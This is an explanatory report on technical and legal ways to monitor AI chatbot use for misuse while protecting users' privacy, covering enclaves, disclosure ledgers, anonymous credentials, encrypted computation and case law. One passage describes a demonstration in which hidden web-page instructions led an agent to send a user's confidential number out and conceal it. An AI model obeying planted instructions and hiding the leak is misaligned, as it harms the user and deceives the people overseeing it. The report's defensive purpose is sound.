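The extra computing is probably manageable. In 2024 tests, Phala Network, a company that sells this kind of computing, found that the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chip slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7%, and the largest models hardly at all. A bigger problem is that users have to trust the chip's maker, whose keys make the signatures meaningful, and trust that the hardware has no exploitable weakness. Researchers have repeatedly recovered secrets from enclaves by observing how long operations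 take or which parts of memory a program uses. In 2025 several academic teams also defeated the protections of current server chips with inexpensive equipment placed between the processor and its memory.

Such physical attacks matter here because the provider or its cloud company owns the building where the machines are. Enclaves therefore protect users well from a curious employee or a remote hacker, but less well from a provider willing to tamper with its own servers.

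A provider won't want to publish its misuse classifier, since attackers could practise against a copy until something got through. But if the classifier is secret, the fingerprint shows users only that it hasn't changed, not what it flags. An independent auditor could inspect the classifier and vouch for it. The fingerprint would also have to cover the classifier's weights and alert threshold. Otherwise the provider could make it flag far more conversations without changing any code.

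Even an honest provider has to change its software often. Anthropic rewrote its biology screen within about two months of launching Fable 5, and each such change would produce a new fingerprint that someone would have to approve. Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy*, an OpenAI engineer's summary of a talk on these systems, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among their difficulties.

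### Recording everything that leaves

An enclave that let nothing out would be of little use for AI agents, which search the web, open documents and send requests to other programs. Each of these actions can reveal part of the user's prompt. Providers also want some information from the enclave so they can monitor safety and diagnose failures.

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule called "confine or declare". Everything derived from a user's data stays inside the enclave unless the system first declares it by recording the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log the user can read. The paper's prototype, CORDE, applies this rule to alerts for the provider just as it does to web searches.

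The system runs a ledger in a second enclave, separate from the model. Before the agent can send data out, the software must submit a declaration to the ledger and receive confirmation that the ledger has stored it permanently. If the ledger fails, the data stays inside. To enforce this order, the programming tools label every value that comes from a user's prompt and reject code that could write a labelled value anywhere else without a declaration.

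The provider runs the ledger, so the design also has to stop the provider from hiding records. Each user's declarations are numbered consecutively, so a missing number reveals a deletion. The user's software sends a new random value with each request to read the ledger, and the ledger signs that value together with the latest record number, which prevents the provider from showing an old version. A provider might also keep two ledgers, one for the real declarations and a clean one to show the user. Each ledger therefore creates its own secret key, and the user checks that the enclave running the model reports to the same ledger that signed the records.

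In one demonstration, a user gave an agent a confidential reference number and told it not to send the number to outside services. The user then asked for a café's opening hours. A web page the agent read contained hidden instructions to send the number to another address and not mention it, and the agent followed them. Its answer gave only the opening hours, but the ledger recorded the outgoing request, including the number.

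The researchers then had the provider investigate without seeing the secret. A second AI model read the saved conversation inside the enclave and wrote a report of at most 150 words, identifying the web page as the cause and leaving out the number. The system also declared this report before releasing it, so the user could see exactly what the provider had learned. A provider could investigate a misuse alert similarly.

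Declaring data adds very little time to an agent's tasks. Shiina and colleagues ran an agent on 723 tasks using services such as simulated versions of Amazon and Spotify. The average task took 153.66 seconds without declarations and 154.34 seconds with them, an increase of 0.44%. Each declaration took about 43 milliseconds, and the average task needed about 18.5 of them. All 13,402 requests that arrived at the outside services matched a declaration. One ledger on three machines could store about 880 declarations a second, which the researchers estimate is enough for roughly 7,300 such agents at once.

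The comparison system also ran inside an enclave, so the 0.44% excludes any overhead from the enclave itself. The percentage was also low because the model was slow. If a faster model finished each task in 15 seconds, the same declarations would add about 5% to the running time, which most people would still accept in return for a full record of what left the enclave.

CORDE gives users evidence of a disclosure but does not prevent one. Somebody has to read the records, and few people will check 18 entries after every task. The design also assumes that the provider won't do anything that leaves suspicious traces, such as declaring scrambled text that only the provider can decode. Users have to trust the hardware, the login system and the software that runs the model, and the design does not cover leaks through timing. If enough of the ledger's machines crash at once, the records are lost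 and the user sees an error that looks much like tampering.

If the ledger shows users every disclosure, an attacker could see which request set off a misuse alert, reword it and try again. The ledger could instead show immediately that an alert had gone to the provider, but reveal its contents a month later. This would slow probing, but innocent users would also have to wait to find out what the provider had learned.

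OpenAI's Private Safety Processing instead shows the company only each alert's category and severity. Shiina and colleagues point out that each review reveals little, but many reviews together could reveal more. If each review could end in one of 32 results, including "no alert", each result would carry five bits of information. A thousand reviews could then carry 5,000 bits, enough for about 625 characters of text, which could include a password or a patient's diagnosis. This would happen only if someone had built the reviewing software to smuggle text out, but a technical guarantee is meant to rule that out. A ledger would help because the user could see every result.

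### Studying groups of conversations

A provider can learn how people in general use its model without reading anyone's conversation. In Anthropic's Clio system, which Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024, Claude first briefly summarizes each conversation, leaving out names and other private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and Claude gives each group a title and a description. Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or accounts, and Claude checks the remaining descriptions for anything that could identify someone. An analyst might see that many people ask for help with website code, but not who they are or what they are building.

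The researchers created 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics to test whether the groups were accurate. Clio identified the topics with 94% accuracy, compared with about 5% for random guessing. The researchers also checked for private details at each stage and found fewer as the data moved from conversations to group descriptions.

Clio hides individual conversations from the analysts, but Anthropic's software still processes the full text on Anthropic's machines. Users have to trust the company to run the system as described and a model to judge what is private. Differential privacy offers a stronger guarantee. It adds a controlled amount of randomness to the results, so that including or leaving out one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a small factor, usually written e^ε. A smaller ε gives more privacy but less accurate results. Shiina and colleagues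 cite a 2025 system called Urania that applies differential privacy to chatbot conversations.

Anthropic has used Clio since 2024, and it costs little to run because a small model can write the summaries. Clio revealed a network of accounts that used similar prompts to write spam for search engines, although no single conversation looked like abuse. But to act on such a finding, Anthropic has to trace the group back to its accounts, and the analysis is then no longer anonymous.

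Clio is much worse at finding one dangerous person. Suppose the smallest group it shows contains 50 accounts. A gang using 20 accounts would never appear. Lowering the limit to one would reveal the gang, but it would also expose everyone else with an unusual interest. Clio can show a provider that its classifier keeps flagging toxicologists or that a new kind of fraud is spreading. To find someone planning an attack, the provider needs to examine individual histories.

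### Proof of approval without a name

Vetting creates a file that connects a person's name to everything they ask. An anonymous credential is a digital token that breaks this connection by proving a fact about its holder, such as that they have been vetted, without revealing who they are.

The simplest version uses a blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum invented in the early 1980s. It works like signing an envelope lined with carbon paper, where the signature goes through to a document that the signer can't see. In a common form, the issuer has a public number e and a secret number d, chosen so that raising a number to the power e and then to the power d gives the original number back. (All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large public number.)

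The hospital's software picks a random token m and a random number r to disguise it, then sends the issuer m·rᵉ. The issuer, having checked that the hospital is approved, raises this to the power d and returns mᵈ·r. The software divides by r to get mᵈ, a valid signature on m. When the hospital later uses the token, the provider can verify the signature but can't tell which approved customer received it, because the issuer didn't see m when signing.

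Apple uses single-use tokens of this kind in Private Cloud Compute to confirm that a request is legitimate without linking it to a person. The Privacy Pass standard does something similar for websites that want to keep out bots.

A provider also needs to limit how much one person can use the model. *ZK API Usage Credits*, a February 2026 proposal by Davide Crapis and Vitalik Buterin, applies a technique called a rate-limiting nullifier to paid AI services. A user makes one deposit and receives a fixed set of numbered tickets. Each request comes with a zero-knowledge proof that it uses a valid ticket, but the provider can't link one request to another or to the deposit.

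Someone who uses the same ticket twice reveals their own secret key. The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line. Let k be the user's key and a be a number computed from k and the ticket. A request that corresponds to the number x must include

y = k + a·x.

Suppose k is 7 and a is 3. A request with x = 2 gives y = 13. Infinitely many lines pass through that point, so the provider learns nothing about k. If the user spends the same ticket on a second request with x = 5, giving y = 22, the provider can work out that the slope a is 3 and the key k is 7, and it can take the deposit. Real systems apply the same principle using enormous numbers and remainder arithmetic.

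Crapis and Buterin also suggest a second deposit for users who break the provider's rules, for example by asking for help with a weapon. The provider could destroy this deposit but not keep it, so it wouldn't profit from false accusations. But losing a few hundred dollars won't deter a criminal who expects to make millions from ransomware, so restricted models also need a way to bar people.

Cryptographers have known since at least 2007 how to block an anonymous user without identifying them. Each visit leaves a tag that only the user's credential could have produced. If a visit was abusive, the provider adds that visit's tag to a public blocklist. Anyone who wants to come back has to prove, again in zero knowledge, that their credential did not produce any tag on the list. Honest users can do this without revealing which visits were theirs, but the abuser can't. The proof takes more computation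 as the list grows, so a large service would need short lists or credentials that expire.

No major AI provider appears to offer vetted access to a restricted model on these terms, and there are some good reasons for caution. An anonymous credential is easier to lend or sell because the provider can't tell when someone else is using it. It also hides a user only among other holders of the same credential, so if only one approved hospital uses a certain brand of patient records software, a question about that software identifies the hospital. An enclave can hide the question from the provider's staff, so credentials and enclaves work much better together than separately.

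A more serious conflict is that a provider can't look for patterns across requests if it can't tell which ones came from the same person. One compromise is a credential that produces a new pseudonym every month, so the monitoring software could link an unnamed user's requests within a month but not across months. A patient attacker could spread an operation over several pseudonyms, but could also wait out a 30-day storage rule.

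### Computing on encrypted text

The strongest protection would be to run the model on text that stays encrypted throughout, which homomorphic encryption makes possible in principle. The user encrypts the prompt and keeps the only key, the provider computes on the encrypted data, and the user decrypts the result to get the same answer the model would have given to the plain text. Users have to trust only the mathematics and their own device, not the provider or a chip maker.

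A neural network mostly multiplies and adds, which suits this method. But the software has to approximate other steps, such as picking the largest of several numbers, with long sequences of multiplications and additions. Each operation also adds a little noise to the encrypted numbers, and the software has to run a slow process to reduce that noise before it corrupts the result.

An alternative is to split the prompt into random-looking pieces and send them to several companies, which compute the answer together. None of them can read the prompt unless they collude. In 2023, one such system, PUMA, took about five minutes to produce one token with a version of Meta's LLaMA that has 7 billion weights. At that rate, an answer of 500 tokens would take almost 42 hours. Researchers have since found faster methods, but the strongest models are far larger, and their long reasoning adds to the work.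 Encrypted computation is practical today for much smaller jobs, such as when Apple matches a landmark in someone's photo against a database without learning what the photo shows.

Encrypted computation is also poorly suited to monitoring. The provider could run its classifier on the encrypted prompt, but the result would be encrypted as well, and only the user could read it. Oddly, the provider could still block harmful answers. If f is an encrypted value that equals 1 for a flagged request and 0 otherwise, the provider can compute

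(1 − f) × answer + f × refusal

and return the result without learning whether it was the answer or the refusal. An attacker could then try thousands of variations of a jailbreak while the provider noticed nothing, so the screen would need to be very strong or the quota very small. To receive alerts, the provider would need a further protocol that revealed the flag and nothing else. Even if computing on encrypted text became cheap, someone would still have to decide what that flag covers.

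### One design, two requests

A provider could combine most of these methods. In one design, an independent body vets users and gives them credentials that produce a new pseudonym each month. Requests travel through a relay run by another company. The model, a fast classifier and a slower second check all run in an attested enclave, which keeps 30 days of encrypted history for each pseudonym. Only enclaves running approved software can get the key to that history. An alert contains a category, a severity and the pseudonym. The enclave records each alert in a ledger before sending it.

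The hospital's engineer describes the flaw in the patient records software and asks whether an intruder could exploit it. The engineer's computer checks the enclave's fingerprint, encrypts the question and attaches proof that a vetted defender is asking. Inside the enclave, the classifier flags the question as related to hacking and passes it to the second check. That check reviews the month's history, finds a series of questions about protecting one system and raises no alert. The engineer gets an answer. The provider learns that some vetted defender sent a request of a certain length at a certain time.

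In the second request, someone with a security tester's credential asks for a program that encrypts every file on a named company's network and deletes the backups. Over the previous two weeks, the same user has asked, under the same pseudonym, about that company's staff and remote-access system. The second check blocks the answer and raises an alert for severe ransomware activity. The enclave declares the alert and sends it to the provider, which suspends the pseudonym.

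The tester may have a contract for this work, since companies pay for simulated ransomware attacks. The provider can't tell from the label, so it leaves a message for the pseudonym asking for proof of permission. A model inside the enclave could also write a short, declared report on whether the conversation mentions a contract, as in the café demonstration. If the tester sends a signed authorisation, the provider restores access, but the tester gives up some anonymity. If no reply comes, the provider adds the pseudonym to the blocklist, and the holder can't get a new pseudonym the next month.

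| Who | Learns from the engineer's request | Learns from the tester's request |
|---|---|---|
| The vetting body | Nothing | Nothing, unless someone has the authority to unlock the name |
| The relay | The sender's internet address and the time | The same |
| The provider's staff | That a vetted defender asked something | The category, the severity and the pseudonym |
| The user | The answer | The refusal and a record of the alert |
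| Analysts studying trends | One more request in a large group | Nothing about this user, if the group is too small to show |

Some cases would justify finding out who a tester is, for example if an attack on a hospital seemed to be hours away. The vetting body could keep an encrypted copy of each name and split the key between two other organisations, so that neither could unlock a name alone. Splitting the key protects users only if the two organisations are independent. Unlocking a name would also take time, possibly too much if the attack was under way.

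The combination might add less than a tenth to the computing needed for an answer, if the figures for enclaves and declarations hold for larger models and the second check is run on only a few requests. Building and auditing it would cost far more than the extra computing, and investigations would be slower than if staff could open the conversation. Nobody has put all the parts together. OpenAI's pairing of Private Inference with Private Safety Processing comes closest, but OpenAI still knows which customer it is serving.

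A state that gets a front company through vetting would be the hardest case. The design would hide the company's requests just as it hides the hospital's, and the provider would depend entirely on the classifier and the second check to detect misuse. Human reviewers might do better, but they would have to read many innocent conversations.

### Who decides what triggers an alert

An alert has to reveal something to be useful. Even in the combined design, the provider learns that the software classified a particular unnamed user's activity as severe ransomware activity, and a false alert could harm an innocent person. Cryptography can limit what the provider learns to a short label, but someone still has to choose the labels and decide how suspicious a conversation must be to receive one.

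The same machinery would work just as well with a different list. A company could add leaked documents or criticism of itself, and a government could ask it to add material about abortion or protests. Apple faced this objection in 2021 when it announced a system to detect known images of child sexual abuse on iPhones. Apple would have learned nothing until an account had about 30 matches, and the system would have used only images listed by child-safety organisations in at least two countries. Critics replied that a government could still demand a longer list, and users could not see what was on it. Apple delayed the system within weeks and dropped it the following year.

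AI providers face a harder version of this problem. Apple's list would have contained fingerprints of particular images, so it could have been fixed and counted. A misuse classifier is a model, and nobody can tell from its weights what it will flag. Retraining it to detect malware better might unintentionally make it start flagging protest flyers.

Users could still get fairly good evidence that a provider had not widened its alerts. The provider could publish the alert categories in plain language and record a fingerprint of each classifier version's weights and thresholds in a public log. An outside auditor could then test each new version on the same collection of lawful but sensitive prompts, such as questions about abortion, drafts of crime novels and instructions for finding spyware on a phone. If version 12 flagged three of 10,000 prompts and version 13 flagged 90, the auditor could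 refuse to approve version 13, and users' devices would not connect to it. The auditor would have to keep the prompts secret, or the provider could train a classifier to pass the test.

The ledger records every alert, so publishing the monthly total in each category would provide a second check without identifying anyone. A sudden jump might mean that misuse had increased, but the provider would have to explain it. A few users could also volunteer to publish their own records, which would reveal a new kind of alert that the provider hadn't announced.

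These measures make it difficult to widen the list secretly, but they do not stop a provider from widening it openly or a government from ordering the provider to do so. Users of a hosted model would see the new fingerprint and category, and could then accept them or stop using the model.

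## Legal limits on using and disclosing what monitoring finds

Encryption and attestation can show users what leaves a provider's servers, but a court can still order the provider to hand over whatever it can read, and the provider can openly use that material for new purposes. Only legal rules can prevent either, and in late 2026 those rules depend heavily on who wants the records. A detective would probably need a warrant to read the hospital engineer's description of the flaw, while a company suing the hospital may only have to persuade a judge that the description is relevant.

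### Searches by the state

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from unreasonable searches. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), courts have asked whether officials intruded on something a person could reasonably expect to keep private. If so, officials normally need a warrant. A judge should issue one only if there is good reason to expect evidence of a crime, and the warrant must specify what officials may look for.

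For decades the Fourth Amendment gave little protection to records that people had left with a company. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), about bank records, and *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), about dialled phone numbers, the Supreme Court held that people who voluntarily give information to a third party lose their expectation of privacy in it. Applied literally, this "third-party doctrine" would leave chatbot conversations unprotected, because the user has sent them to a company.

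The Court narrowed the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators had obtained months of a robbery suspect's phone location records without a warrant. The Court held that this was a search, because the records revealed so much about the suspect's life and nobody can carry a phone without creating them. In 2025, de Mello Barreto applied the same reasoning to AI. Conversations with a chatbot can reveal intimate thoughts directly, and the number of people using chatbots was growing fast. The argument for protection was weakest on lack of choice, since a user decides to type each question.

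That weakness has mattered less since the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. Police investigating a robbery at a Virginia credit union had obtained location data from Google for phones within 150 metres. The government argued that Okello Chatrie had chosen to turn on the feature that recorded his location. The majority replied that people don't give up their privacy by using ordinary features of a phone. It also compared the data to emails, documents and photographs, which users regard as their own even when Google stores them.

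A prompt is much more like an email than a bank record, so police who want to read one would be wise to get a warrant. But the law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records* that the comparison was dicta, a remark that doesn't bind lower courts. Justice Gorsuch reached the same result for a different reason. He considered the location data Chatrie's personal property, CyberScoop reported. On that view, a chatbot's terms of service could affect its users' constitutional rights, because the terms often state who owns the conversation.

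Even a warrant requirement leaves gaps. The warrant in *Chatrie* named no suspect and covered everyone near the credit union, and the Court left lower courts to decide whether such a warrant is valid. Google received its first of these "geofence" warrants from police in 2016, then 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

A similar order to a chatbot provider would demand the names of everyone who had asked about a certain poison. Police already make such requests to search engines, and state courts disagree about whether they need a warrant. According to Paul, Weiss, Colorado's top court has required one and Pennsylvania's has not. An AI provider could answer a much broader request than a search engine can, because its classifiers can find people who discussed a subject, whatever words they used. Google solved a similar problem in July 2025 by storing location histories on users' phones,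 and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for them.

Courts may also let prosecutors use evidence from an unlawful search. The trial judge in Chatrie's case thought the warrant plainly violated the Fourth Amendment, but admitted the evidence because the officers had relied on the warrant in good faith.

#### When a company searches for the government

The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government. If Anthropic scans conversations for its own reasons and reports a crime, courts will usually treat the scan as a private search. But if a law forces Anthropic to scan, the company may count as a government agent. Otherwise the government could evade the Amendment by ordering companies to run searches that the police are not allowed to run.

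The Supreme Court took this approach in *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), when it applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that private railways ran under federal rules. It upheld the tests because they served railway safety rather than ordinary policing. A government could make a similar argument for scanning for pandemic weapons, though the argument would weaken if the results went straight to prosecutors. If the argument failed, courts might exclude the evidence, and the scanning law could make bioterrorists harder to convict.

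De Mello Barreto compares two existing American laws that avoid ordering companies to search. The table adds forced scanning for contrast.

| Model | What the company must do | Legal position | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting, as for child sexual abuse material | Report what it finds | Appeals courts have upheld it | Companies may choose not to look |
| Record-keeping, as for banks | Keep records of customers and transactions, and report large ones | The Supreme Court upheld it in 1974 | Conversations are more intimate than bank records |
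| Forced scanning | Search every conversation for listed dangers | Uncertain, as the company may be an agent of the state | Everyone is searched without suspicion |

Under the first model, online services must report child sexual abuse material to a national centre, but the law doesn't require them to search for it. As an appeals court wrote in *United States v. Rosenow*, "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching". A similar California bill for AI, SB 1047, would have required developers to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, but the governor vetoed it. A law that requires AI companies to report what they find, but not to search, could give them a reason to see less of what their users do. Meta, for example, reports abuse images that it finds on public Facebook pages but can't detect them in encrypted WhatsApp messages.

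The second model comes from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. The Supreme Court upheld the Act partly because the government still needed legal process to get the records and the law covered only certain kinds of transaction. A law requiring AI companies to keep everyone's conversations would lack the second limit, and it would be even harder to defend after *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*.

One way to narrow such a law is to keep records only after an alarm. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, describe cloud companies saving and inspecting particular logs only when a highly precise detector finds signs of, say, work on a pathogen. They doubt that this would be legally and commercially viable at the scale required. Waiting for an alarm would also lose the earlier requests that often explain a suspicious one.

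De Mello Barreto's proposal adds safeguards to the narrow scanning rules described in "How monitoring affects what users say and ask". A law could bar companies from sending the government unflagged conversations in bulk, set up independent boards to watch for additions to the list of dangers, and let users sue if somebody improperly opened their data. These rules are sensible, but the ban on using the data for lesser crimes would be hard to maintain. Sooner or later a scan for bioweapons would turn up clear evidence of a murder, and few politicians would defend a law that made the police ignore it. Making an exception for murder would then make it easier to add others.

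Whether scanning is voluntary or forced can also be unclear. Before the US government lifted its export controls in June 2026, Anthropic reportedly agreed to actively look for security risks. A defendant whom Anthropic later reported could argue that the government had in effect ordered the search.

In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), an appeals court held that an investigator needed a warrant to open images that Google's software had flagged but no Google employee had viewed. Other appeals courts have disagreed in similar cases. If the *Wilson* approach prevails, police will need a warrant to read conversations that only a provider's software has read.

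### Exposure in court

In a civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. The Fourth Amendment provides little protection against these demands because they usually come from a private party. Once a company expects a lawsuit, it has to keep evidence it would otherwise delete, a duty known as a litigation hold.

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. It wanted users' conversations as evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced its articles. In May 2025 a magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including logs of chats that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. The order covered consumers and ordinary API customers, but not customers with zero data retention. It applied to new conversations until late September.

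In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant chats. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order in January 2026 and held that she did not have to choose the least intrusive method.

The users had done nothing wrong and were not part of the case. Removing names protects many of them well enough, but a detailed question about unusual software could still identify the hospital that sent it. The hold also showed that a court order can override a promise to delete data.

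Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the first order by proposing an "AI privilege". A privilege lets people keep certain communications out of court, even when they would be useful evidence. US law protects what clients tell their lawyers, and in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996) the Supreme Court recognised a similar privilege for psychotherapy, reasoning that patients would not speak frankly without it. Altman argued that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or doctor. Many people use chatbots this way, and those who can't afford a professional may have no better option.

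American courts have not accepted the idea. The leading decision is Judge Jed Rakoff's in *United States v. Heppner* (2026). Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Claude to write roughly 31 documents, some outlining possible defences. He did this without his lawyers' direction and later gave them the documents. FBI agents found the documents when they searched his home.

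Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read Heppner's conversations with Claude. He found that they were not privileged because Claude is not a lawyer and the conversations were not confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy at the time allowed it to train on users' data and disclose it to third parties, including government regulators. Rakoff also found that Heppner had not been seeking legal advice from Claude, which tells users that it can't give any, but he considered this a closer question. Sending the documents to a lawyer afterwards could not make them privileged.

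A federal court in Michigan reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a civil case decided the same month. The plaintiff had no lawyer and had used ChatGPT to prepare the case. The court refused to make the plaintiff hand over the ChatGPT material. It relied on the work-product doctrine, which protects documents prepared for a lawsuit. Showing a document to an outsider usually doesn't end this protection unless doing so makes the document likely to reach the opponent, whereas telling an outsider what a lawyer said usually ends attorney-client privilege. Rakoff also considered work product, but held that it did not cover papers Heppner had written on his own initiative.

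Under these two rulings, a person without a lawyer may get more protection for chatbot research than someone with one. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists several questions *Heppner* left open, including whether a business version of an AI tool with a stricter privacy policy would be treated differently. Rakoff suggested that the outcome might be different if a lawyer had told the client to use Claude. The hospital's engineer should therefore talk to the hospital's lawyers before asking a chatbot who might be liable for the flaw.

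Rakoff drew the main objection to Altman's idea from Ira Robbins's essay *Against an AI Privilege*. Existing privileges rest on a relationship with a human professional who owes duties to the client and can lose a licence for breaking them, and a chatbot has no such duties. A broad privilege could also protect the company more than the user. It would have kept evidence from The New York Times, and it could prevent families who sue OpenAI over a death from seeing what ChatGPT wrote.

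When users are not parties to a lawsuit, a narrower rule could require the court to get the evidence in the least intrusive way, such as by letting a neutral expert search the logs on the provider's own machines. This would have protected nearly everyone in the sample of 20 million in the Times case, though it would not have helped Heppner.

### Reports to the police

Altman's comparison leaves out the limits on doctor-patient confidentiality. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's supreme court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens somebody must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Since February 2026, Canada has been debating whether AI companies should have a similar duty.

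On 10 February, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. About 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). CIPPIC, a Canadian internet-law clinic, writes that six of the dead were under 14.

In June 2025, months before the shooting, OpenAI's automated systems flagged conversations in which Van Rootselaar described gun violence, and the company banned the account. It did not contact the police until after the shooting because the conversations had not met its internal threshold of an "imminent" threat, according to Q107's *OpenAI's handling of Tumbler Ridge shooter info opens regulation questions*. *OpenAI pledges to improve safety measures following B.C. shooting* (Shankar, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted in a letter to the Canadian government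 that the shooter had evaded the ban by opening a second account.

OpenAI changed its own rules first, promising a direct contact for Canadian police and stronger criteria for referring cases to them. According to The Logic, OpenAI said it would have reported Van Rootselaar's messages under the new protocols. Altman apologised to the victims, and some of their families are suing the company. In September, media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the shooter (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, The Canadian Press). If those reports are right, OpenAI's screens failed as well as its referral policy, and a duty to report would address only part of what went wrong.

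The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June. *Bill C-34* (2026), by the law firm Torys, explains that large chatbot services would have to reduce the risk of harmful behaviour, including encouraging violence, and take emergency measures in a crisis. A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce these requirements, and fines for offences could reach 5% of a company's global revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater.

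The bill as introduced does not require companies to report threats to the police, but they would have to publish a safety plan that includes any criteria they have for doing so. The Legal 500's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* describes this as a duty to disclose policies and statistics rather than a duty to act. Ten months after the shooting, the bill is not yet law, and each company in Canada still decides whether to report threats. On 5 December, MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported that a parliamentary committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year.

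#### How high to set the threshold

The Government of British Columbia (2026) wants a single national threshold for reporting credible threats of violence, and its attorney general, Niki Sharma, criticised the bill for lacking one. In September she also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat* (The Canadian Press, 2026).

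There is a good case for her position. OpenAI judged these conversations serious enough for a ban but kept the information from the only people who could have visited the user. Its new criteria may be better, but it can change them again at any time, and its competitors may choose different ones. A ban alone does little to protect the public if the user can quickly open another account. US and Canadian law already allow companies to disclose information in an emergency, so a duty to disclose would mostly replace each company's discretion with a common rule.

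The case for a high reporting threshold depends on how many people write about violence without meaning to commit any. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 million people use a chatbot, and in one year 5,000 of them write something that looks like a plan to hurt somebody, but only ten mean it. If the company reports all 5,000, the police will investigate 499 harmless people for every dangerous one. If a stricter rule produces 100 reports that include six of the ten, that ratio falls to about 16 to one, and the police can investigate every case properly. But four of the ten dangerous people will go unreported, and somebody like Van Rootselaar might be among them.

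A false report to police can do serious damage. Armed officers could come to the home of a novelist who has months of notes on a fictional shooting, and someone in a mental health crisis could react badly to such a visit. A cybersecurity lawyer quoted by paNOW said that reporting every suspicion is "just not workable".

Luke Neilson of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, a Canadian group campaigning against the bill, thinks it already goes too far, and argues in an article for The Epoch Times that companies facing large fines and vague duties will report too much. Section 51 would require them to interrupt a conversation when a user expresses an intention to cause death or serious injury, and refer the user to a suitable crisis service. To do this, they would have to check every conversation. Reports could also give police private messages they would otherwise need a judge's permission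 to see.

Neilson may be right about the incentives, but a clear threshold would probably weaken them. A company that doesn't know what it must report has good reason to report every doubtful case. A law could define a credible threat and protect companies that reasonably decide a case falls short of that definition. Canada's constitution would limit such a law. The Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) notes that a law authorising searches must not intrude on privacy more than is reasonably necessary.

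"Imminent" seems too strict a test for messages that a company reads months before an attack. A better test might require a specific target, some means of carrying out the attack and signs of a real intention, whether or not the attack is about to happen. A specialist body could receive the reports and pass on only those that justify a police visit, much as the American centre for child abuse reports sits between companies and investigators. This would add some delay and create another collection of sensitive files, so the law would need to set a short deadline for deleting reports that led to no action.

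Nobody can know what the police would have done with a report in June 2025, eight months before the attack. The case shows that a company can notice a dangerous person and fail to tell anyone, but not how many harmless people would have been reported under the same rule.

### Other uses by the provider

A provider that collects conversations to catch criminals could later use them to train a model, design a competing product or write a public case study. Purpose limitation, a rule that data collected for one purpose may not be used for another, is meant to prevent this. It is a central principle of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

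The GDPR covers personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. A company must tell people why it is collecting their data and have a legal basis for doing so. If it wants to use the data for a new purpose without consent, it must generally consider how closely that purpose relates to the old one, what people would expect and what harm they might suffer. Using a flagged conversation to correct the classifier that flagged it would probably be compatible with safety monitoring, but searching it for research ideas probably would not.

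The regulation also allows a company to keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires. It sets no fixed period, so a provider has to justify the one it chooses. Keeping data for thirty days to detect linked attacks is fairly easy to justify, but keeping flagged conversations for two years is harder, particularly if reviewers have already decided the flag was wrong.

People can ask for a copy of their data, normally within a month, and in some circumstances have it corrected or deleted. In *Pankki S* (2023), a case brought by a former bank customer who wanted to know who had looked at the customer's records, the EU's Court of Justice held that people can also learn when and why staff consulted their data, though usually not the employees' names. This might help the biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who wondered whether Anthropic's staff had seen unpublished work in a private Claude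 account. If Mestre used Claude in Denmark, such a request could produce a dated list of every time someone opened the account, or a statement that nobody had, though this would depend on Anthropic keeping accurate logs and answering honestly.

Rights like these are slow to enforce. Canada's privacy commissioner and three provincial regulators began investigating ChatGPT in 2023 and published their findings in May 2026. Daily Sabah's *Canadian probe finds ChatGPT maker OpenAI violated privacy laws* reports that Canadians faced obstacles when they tried to see, correct or delete their data. OpenAI agreed to changes, but according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT*, the investigation focused on early models. Most people had switched to newer ones by the time the regulators finished.

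The best objection to purpose limitation is that companies can define their purposes broadly. "Keeping our services safe" could cover almost anything a provider does with a conversation. Regulators can reject a purpose that is too vague, but they usually see only what the company has written down. A ledger like the one described in "Technical ways to monitor without exposing users" would give them better evidence to check. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed loosening the rules, with amendments that would make it easier to develop AI with personal data and let companies refuse access requests they consider abusive.

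The United States has no general federal law like the GDPR. California and some other states give consumers rights to see and delete their data, and California also restricts uses that people would not reasonably expect. Elsewhere, users depend mostly on the provider's promises. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its published privacy policy, but the company can often avoid this by writing a more permissive policy. Such a policy can hurt users, as it did in Heppner's case, where Rakoff relied on the provider's policy to find that the conversations were not confidential.

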